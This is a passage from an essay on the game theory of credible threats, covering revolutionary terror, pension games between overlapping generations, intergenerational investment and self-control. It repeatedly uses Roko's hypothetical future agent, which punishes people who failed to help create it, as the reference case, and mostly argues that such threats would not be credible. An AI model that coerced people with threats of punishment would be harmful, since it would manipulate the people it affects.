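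The many-person game also requires that people become more willing to help when they expect others to. This isn't always true of protests. In an experiment reported in *Protests as strategic games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) told potential participants in Hong Kong's antiauthoritarian movement about other people's plans to attend an upcoming protest. According to Shadmehr's summary in *Protest Puzzles* (2019), people who learned that others were more likely to protest became less likely to protest themselves. Perhaps they thought they weren't needed.

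This doesn't refute the many-person game, because in that game the prospect of punishment makes people want to do as others do. But it suggests that a future agent without a credible threat couldn't rely on early helpers to attract more. People who wanted Bob to exist and had no reason to fear him might leave the work to others once they learned that others were helping.

Apolte (2016), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Revolution and Dictatorship*, adds that Tullock overlooked revolutions that people bring about unintentionally, through individual acts that involve little sacrifice. Bob might similarly come to exist through the work of people who had never heard of his threat and had ordinary reasons to develop the technology. In the many-person game, *t* would then be 0 or less. Alice's help would not affect whether he existed, and she would only need to consider whether *d* was above 20%.

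### Why a regime might punish when Bob would not

The French Revolution is a detailed example of punishment for doing too little. Rouanet (2024), in *On the tendency of revolutions to devour their own children*, argues that revolutionaries used violence against their own side to stop people from leaving the work to others. In his model, the revolutionaries punish whoever contributes least. Each person's effort has two parts. One comes from her share of the revolution's benefits and shrinks as more people take part. The other depends on the size of the punishment, so it can keep people working even in a very large movement.

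Rouanet cites a classification of suspects during the Terror of 1793–94 that includes "the indifferent" alongside royalists and other enemies. In September 1793, the National Convention decreed eight days in prison for a woman found without a cockade, the badge of the Revolution. If officials caught her without one again, they would treat her as a suspect and imprison her until the war ended.

These punishments changed what people did in public, though not always as the authorities wanted. In January 1794, the secret police reported that some subscribers to the newspaper *Le Vieux Cordelier* had cancelled for fear of looking like moderates. They bought it from street sellers instead. Bob would have to distinguish real help from this kind of display, or people could avoid punishment without doing much for him.

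The revolutionaries had several reasons to punish that Bob lacks in the basic game. They needed soldiers, supplies and public support, so punishing one person could make others contribute more. The people they punished were alive and might otherwise have joined their enemies. They could also give a victim's job or property to a supporter. Any of these benefits could outweigh the payoff of 1 that Bob loses by punishing in the basic game. The leaders were also present while people were choosing, so they could make threats openly and carry some out as a warning.

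Rouanet's model predicts that the people who punish will be those who gain most from the revolution and lose least by punishing. This suggests that *d* could also be high for a regime because the few supporters willing to punish may take charge of punishment, even if most would rather not punish anyone.

The French case illustrates this theory but doesn't show that the theory explains the Terror. Rouanet acknowledges that revolutionaries also killed each other in struggles for power. In 1870, Friedrich Engels blamed the Terror on frightened people who committed useless cruelties to reassure themselves. Such fear could make a regime punish people even when it gained nothing by doing so.

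The effect of the receding danger is more relevant to Bob. The historian R. R. Palmer wrote that its own success undermined the Committee of Public Safety, which directed the Terror. As foreign armies retreated, people who thought France could do without the Terror had a stronger argument. A regime has a reason to punish people who withhold help it still needs, but that reason weakens as the need passes. Roko's agent would no longer need help with its creation by the time it could punish anyone.

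## Punishment by overlapping generations and by later selves

A new regime can punish people who stood aside, because they are still alive and have something to lose. Similarly, when generations overlap, the young can punish their elders by withholding money and care that the elders may now depend on. The young can't change what their elders did years ago, but if they withhold support because of it, that is an ordinary effect of the elders' choice.

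### The pension game

Suppose people live for two periods, young and then old. Each young person can pay a pension to the current old person, who has no other income. Paying lowers the young person's payoff by 2 and raises the old person's by 5. Alice is young first, Bob is young when Alice is old, and Erin is young when Bob is old. The table shows Alice's lifetime payoff.

| | Bob pays Alice | Bob withholds |
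|---|---|---|
| **Alice pays her elders** | 3 | −2 |
| **Alice withholds** | 5 | 0 |

If Bob's choice doesn't depend on Alice's, she gets 2 more by withholding. Everyone else can reason the same way, so one equilibrium is that nobody ever pays and everyone gets 0.

Now suppose everyone follows the rule of paying the old person unless she wrongly failed to pay when she was young. Alice pays, because Bob will then pay her and she will get 3. If she wrongly withheld, he would withhold too and she would get 0.

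This works only if Bob would punish Alice. If she has wrongly withheld and Bob pays her anyway, he loses 2 now and gets 5 from Erin later, for a total of 3. If he withholds, he has followed the rule, so Erin still pays him and he gets 5. Punishing Alice therefore leaves him 2 better off, whereas in the basic game it would leave him 1 worse off. The rule is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Because Bob gains by punishing, his plan is strictly speaking a warning and not a threat, but economists usually call it a credible threat.

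Bob punishes Alice by keeping money he would otherwise have paid her, so he gains from punishing her. He would have paid her only because Erin would punish him if he didn't, so the threat works only if someone later can punish Bob. An all-powerful agent that answered to nobody would have no selfish reason to support Alice, so it would have no support to withhold as punishment.

If everyone knew who the last young person would be, she would have nobody to pay her later, and the arrangement would unravel like Bob's threats against the line of 20 people. But if there is always some chance *p* of another generation, even if the generations don't go on forever, paying has an expected payoff of 5*p* − 2, so people pay as long as *p* is above 40%.

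### Why the rule has to excuse punishers

A simpler rule, tit-for-tat, would be to treat the old person as she treated her own elders. *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, 1998) explains why this rule isn't subgame-perfect. If Alice has withheld, Bob is supposed to withhold from her. But Erin would then withhold from him, leaving him with 0, when he could have had 3 by paying Alice. He therefore pays Alice even though she withheld, so she had no reason to pay her own elders.

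Another rule, which game theorists call a grim trigger, is to pay only if everyone so far has paid. The punishment is credible because once someone has withheld, nobody expects a pension, so paying would only lose 2. But a single offence ends pensions for everyone who comes later.

The original rule avoids both problems by distinguishing offenders from people who punish them. Offerman and colleagues call this the "defector-detector" principle. Bob can apply it by counting how many people in a row withheld immediately before him. If the number is odd, the last of them withheld wrongly, and Bob should withhold. If it is even, the last of them was punishing someone, and Bob should pay.

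### Where the idea comes from

In *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods* (2003), Rangel credits the pension game to the economist Peter Hammond, who showed in 1975 that selfish generations could sustain pension payments. According to Offerman and colleagues, Hammond thought people would settle on the equilibrium with pensions because they would realise it was in their interest.

In 1986, Jacques Cremer applied similar reasoning to organisations whose members come and go. Members simultaneously choose how hard to work, and output depends on their total effort. Someone about to leave has no selfish reason to work, since nobody can punish her later. Those with time left may work because their colleagues would otherwise stop working too.

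Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a general folk theorem for groups whose generations overlap. If people live and overlap for long enough, an equilibrium can come close to any outcome that benefits everyone. Smith (1992), in *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games*, also extended the folk theorem to these groups.

In folk theorems of this kind, punishing an offender often hurts the punisher too. Other players can reward the punisher, but in some games any such reward would also benefit the offender. Theorists usually rule those games out with an extra assumption about payoffs. Kandori doesn't need that assumption, because the punishers can collect their reward after the offender has died.

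A reward could also make the threat in the basic game credible. Bob loses 1 by punishing Alice, but he will still do it if Erin will later give him help worth 5 to him only on the condition that he has punished any refusal. Unlike the people in the earlier line, Erin isn't afraid of Bob, so she needs another reason to reward him, such as the prospect of losing someone else's help if she doesn't.

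Overlap may raise cooperation less in practice than these theorems allow. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (Xu and Potters, 2018) studied two-person organisations, some of which replaced one member at a time and others both at once. When membership overlapped, newcomers responded to what had happened before they arrived, but this didn't raise cooperation substantially.

### What happens if the young see only the recent past

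To tell an offender from a punisher, Bob may need to know about choices made long before he was born. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, found that even mild limits on this knowledge can make the arrangement fail.

Suppose each young person sees only the latest choice. Alice has wrongly withheld, and Bob is supposed to punish her by withholding from her. Erin will see that he withheld but not why. If she would treat him as an offender, he does better to pay Alice. If she would assume he was punishing someone, he can withhold from anyone, including people who paid.

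Seeing further back doesn't help. Suppose everyone sees the last five choices. When Erin chooses, she can't see the oldest choice that Bob saw. It can't affect how she treats him, so he has no reason to respond to it. The same is true of everyone else, so people respond to at most the last four choices. But if Erin responds to only four, Bob has no reason to respond to more than three, and so on until nobody responds to any earlier choice, which means that nobody punishes and nobody pays.

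This argument assumes that people don't randomise. If they do, pensions can survive even when people see only one choice. Suppose everyone always pays an old person who paid, and has a 60% chance of paying one who withheld. Alice then gets 5 − 2 = 3 if she pays, and 0.6 × 5 = 3 on average if she withholds. Since she is indifferent, she is willing to follow this pattern, and so is everyone else.

Bhaskar shows that this solution fails if people's payoffs vary slightly at random, because the equilibria with randomising disappear and nobody pays pensions. In the example, someone who likes money slightly more than average would no longer be indifferent, so she would withhold whether or not her elders had paid. Someone who likes it slightly less would always pay. Neither would be responding to whether the old person had paid, so the old person would have had no reason to pay. Yoon (2001), in *An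 Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, also found that cooperation fails in certain classes of games if newcomers see only recent history.

Generations that want to hold their elders to account need either the full history or a record, kept by an institution they trust, of whether each old person is in good standing. The record is enough because the institution would already have worked out which refusals were justified.

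### Investing for people not yet born

The pension game makes Alice help people older than she is. Rangel asks whether selfish people would also invest in education or the environment for later generations. They wouldn't if this were the only decision each generation made, because Alice would keep the benefits of earlier generations' investments even if she refused to invest herself.

Rangel solves this by linking the investment to pensions. People in his model live for three periods, and in middle age they decide how much to give the old and how much to invest for the future. Under his rule, Alice gets a pension only if she has both paid the old and invested. Suppose investing leaves her *f* worse off. She gets 3 − *f* if she follows the rule. If she breaks it, she might as well neither pay nor invest, and she gets 0. So she is willing to invest as long as *f* is no more than 3.

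The punishment is again profitable for the punisher. If Alice breaks the rule, Bob withholds her pension but still makes his own investment, which leaves him with 5 − *f* instead of 3 − *f*. Pensions resume in the next generation, so only Alice suffers. Rangel proves that if any equilibrium can sustain a given pattern of pensions and investment, a rule like this can too. His version also punishes anyone who pays an offender.

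The people who benefit from the investment may be born long after Alice has died. They can't punish her, but the generation that will support her in old age can. Rangel's model is the closest worked-out parallel to Roko's story because the selfish people in it help others who don't exist yet, out of fear of what a later generation would do. The model requires no acausal reasoning, since the punishers will meet Alice and can find out what she did.

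A linked rule could even make people help create Bob, if Bob is again Roko's agent rather than a member of the next generation. Alice would lose 2 by helping him, which is less than the 3 she would lose without a pension, so she would help if the next generation refused pensions to people who hadn't. Bob would not have to threaten anybody. But the next generation would first have to settle on this rule, and nothing in the model makes them more likely to choose it than a rule about schools or forests.

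Whether the rule can sustain an investment does not depend on how much good the investment does. With these numbers, selfish generations could sustain a project that leaves each of them 2 worse off and brings later people almost nothing, but not one that leaves each of them 4 worse off and brings later people 1,000. Rangel notes that cheap programmes may therefore win support over more expensive ones with much larger net benefits.

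Guaranteeing the pension removes the threat. If the law makes everyone pay and receive it, Alice gets 3 without investing and 3 − *f* if she invests, so she doesn't invest. A legal minimum for investment strengthens the threat. If everyone must invest 1, someone who invests only that and pays no pension ends with −1 instead of 0. This makes breaking the rule worse, so the most the rule can require rises from 3 to 4.

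Rangel also studies a version in which people vote on pensions and investment. They live for nine decades, two as children, five as workers and two in retirement. Individual votes are secret, so later voters can only punish a whole generation for the result of an election. People in their last decade always vote against investing, because nobody can punish them afterwards. The investment can still pass if people in the previous four decades of life have more to gain from keeping the pension system than they pay in tax for the investment. Rangel cites Henning Bohn's 1998 calculation that the American system was worth keeping for voters at or above the median age.

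This shows that such a link could work, but Rangel doubts that politics has produced one, since public debate doesn't seem to connect pensions with the environment. He finds the idea more plausible in families, and quotes a bumper sticker: "Be nice to your children, they will pick your nursing home." Even there, it is hard to tell fear of neglect from affection. Rangel's conclusions change if people care about their descendants' overall welfare as they care about their own, because they would then invest without any threat.

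### Whether people use the threat

Offerman and colleagues tested the pension game on 77 people at Tilburg University. Participants chose one after another, and each could see all earlier choices. Someone who cooperated earned 50 guilders if the next person also cooperated and 15 if not. Someone who defected earned 70 if the next person cooperated and 30 if not. After each choice, there was a 90% chance that another person would follow. Participants also wrote down what they would do in every situation they might face.

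In one version, participants received advice to cooperate if everyone before them had done so and to defect otherwise. The advice was based on an earlier participant's suggestion and explained why this would be in everyone's interest.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative choices | 5 of 31 | 11 of 30 |
| Strategies that always defect | 28 of 39 | 16 of 38 |
| Strategies that always cooperate | 5 of 39 | 2 of 38 |
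| Strategies that follow the advice | – | 8 of 38 |
| Other strategies that punish defection | 2 of 39 | 12 of 38 |

Without advice, hardly anyone thought of using the threat. With advice, just over half of the strategies punished defection in some way, though the increase in actual cooperation was only marginally significant. But the abstract of the published version, *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), reports that even with advice, most participants used strategies that ignored what earlier people had done.

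Offerman and colleagues then had a computer arrange the written strategies in random order a million times. Without advice, about 18% of choices were cooperative. With advice, cooperation started at 37% but soon fell to 7%, because a single person who always defected could set off the grim trigger for everyone after them. Replacing the advised strategy with the defector-detector rule raised cooperation only to 23%. In all these simulations, people who always defected earned about as much as people who punished defection, or slightly more.

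Some participants were also reluctant to punish. Five who had written down the grim strategy cooperated when their turn came, although it required them to defect. Offerman and colleagues suggest that these participants noticed how harsh the strategy was only when they had to use it.

Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, studied what people do when later groups can't retaliate. Each generation had five people, who shared a pool of 100 units and could each take up to 20. If they took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next generation. If they took more, every later generation got nothing. There was an 80% chance that another generation would follow.

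A selfish person would take 20, but 68% of participants took 10 or less, which was their fair share. The pools still ran out. Of the 18 games that reached a second generation, only four had a full pool at that point, and none had one by the fourth generation. In most groups, a minority had taken enough to deplete the pool for later generations.

Hauser and colleagues then let each group vote on how much to take, with everyone bound by the median vote. All 20 pools now lasted until their games ended. Three people who voted for 10 could overrule two who voted for 20. Voting also reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did, and the share of participants who held back rose to 88%. The vote was much less effective when it bound only three of the five group members. In simulations based on participants' decisions, 1.5% of pools survived 15 generations under this partial vote,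 compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone.

Many people, then, will make sacrifices for later groups that have no power over them, and some won't use a threat even when they could profit from it. The two games are too different to compare their cooperation rates directly, but the second experiment suggests that restraining a selfish minority now can protect later people even if those people have no way to punish.

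### Threats from later selves

A person's later selves can also threaten her. Tomorrow's self can't do anything to today's self, but she can spend the savings or abandon the diet that today's self cares about.

Economists often describe people as present-biased, meaning they give extra weight to the present. In a model that Phelps and Pollak used in 1968 and David Laibson in 1997, a payoff today counts in full, and a payoff *k* days away is multiplied by *βδ*ᵏ. Here *δ* represents ordinary impatience, and *β*, which is less than 1, represents present bias by reducing every future payoff by the same proportion.

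Suppose Alice decides each day whether to save. Saving loses her 2 that day and brings her 3 later. Let *β* be 0.5 and *δ* be 1. Saving today is worth −2 + 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 to her, so she would rather not. Saving tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (−2 + 3) = 0.5, because both the loss and the gain are in the future. She therefore wants to start tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes she will again want to wait a day.

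She can escape by adopting a rule with a punishment. She saves every day, but if she ever breaks the rule, she saves nothing for the next ten days and then starts again. Skipping today would gain her 0.5, but losing the next ten days of saving would lose her 5 by today's standards, so she saves.

The punishment is credible because each later self prefers to carry it out. On each of the ten days, that day's self is better off by 0.5 if she doesn't save, as long as saving wouldn't end the lapse sooner. As in the pension game, the punisher does what would be tempting anyway. The equilibrium consists of the rule and the lapse that follows a breach, though the lapse never happens if Alice sticks to the rule.

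Whether the threat deters Alice also depends on how much she cares about her future. If *β* were 0.2, skipping a day would gain her 1.4, and she would value each lost day of saving at only 0.2. The lapse would then have to last more than seven days to deter her, compared with more than one when *β* is 0.5. If she didn't care about the future at all, no lapse would be long enough.

### Why poverty can weaken self-control

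In *Poverty and Self-Control*, Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (2015) study this kind of self-control in a model where present-biased people can save but can borrow only up to a limit. People control themselves through punishments and rewards that depend on their past behavior. In an earlier version of the paper, Bernheim and colleagues connect these punishments and rewards to the psychiatrist George Ainslie's idea of "personal rules", which they interpret as subgame-perfect equilibria of a game between one person's successive selves.

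Bernheim and colleagues' main result concerns people who are patient enough that they would not always run down their savings, but not patient enough to build them up from any starting point. For these people, there are two thresholds of starting wealth. Above the higher one, personal rules can support saving without limit. Below the lower one, no personal rule can stop a person from spending all the money she has access to. One person can therefore end up rich and another with the same preferences poor because the first started with more.

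Alice's example suggests that this might happen partly because a person with more savings has more for her later selves to waste. If Alice had so little that she could lose only one further day of saving, she would gain 0.5 by breaking the rule and lose 0.5 afterwards, so the threat would no longer deter her.

If the model is right, even temporary help could have lasting effects, because a person lifted above the threshold could then sustain a rule without further help. But the result is theoretical, and it doesn't show how much real poverty works this way or how many people control their spending through such rules.

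### Whether the punisher would rather forgive

All these punishments face the objection that people might agree to forget the offence and start again, which game theorists call renegotiation. If potential offenders can count on it, they have little reason to comply.

The grim trigger is especially vulnerable because, after Alice's offence, Bob and everyone after him would get 0 by following it, but 3 each if they agreed to ignore the offence and restart the pensions. The rule that excuses punishers is less vulnerable, because Bob gets 5 by punishing Alice and only 3 by forgiving her.

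If Alice had something to offer, she might try to bargain with Bob for her pension. Paying it would leave Bob 2 worse off, so she would have to give him at least 2 in return. She would then keep at most 3 of her pension of 5. She would have had 3 if she had followed the rule from the start, so she gains nothing by breaking it.

Forgiveness is a more serious problem for a person's later selves. Suppose Alice has broken her savings rule, and it is the first day of the ten-day lapse. If she forgives herself and saves today, she loses 0.5 by today's standards but gains 0.5 for each of the next nine days, a net gain of 4. She can also decide that yesterday didn't count without anyone else's agreement. But if she foresaw yesterday that she would forgive herself, the prospect of a lapse gave her no reason to keep the rule.

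A shorter lapse is more credible. If it lasts only two days and she forgives herself on the first, she loses 0.5 that day and gains 0.5 the next, so she has no reason to forgive herself. The lapse still deters a breach, which gains her 0.5 and then loses her 1. However, she would prefer to take today off and start saving again tomorrow. She could make the same excuse every day, and if her later selves accepted it each time, she would never save.

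Narayana Kocherlakota proposed a stricter kind of equilibrium in 1996, called reconsideration-proof equilibrium, to deal with such second thoughts. Nozawa (2015), in *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria*, describes it as a refinement of subgame perfection for long-running problems in which people's preferences change over time. It excludes plans that a later self would want to replace with a better one, even if she would have no reason to depart from the plan on her own.

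It isn't clear that we should always require equilibria to survive renegotiation. Rangel declines to rule out equilibria on this basis because he thinks game theory hasn't yet justified doing so. Forgiving an offence may also change what people expect. If Alice lets herself off today, she may reasonably conclude that she will do so again, and the rule will then no longer restrain her. A self who understood this could refuse to forgive even though she would like to start afresh. Whether she can make an exception and still keep the rule depends on how her later selves would interpret the exception, which the payoffs alone don't determine.
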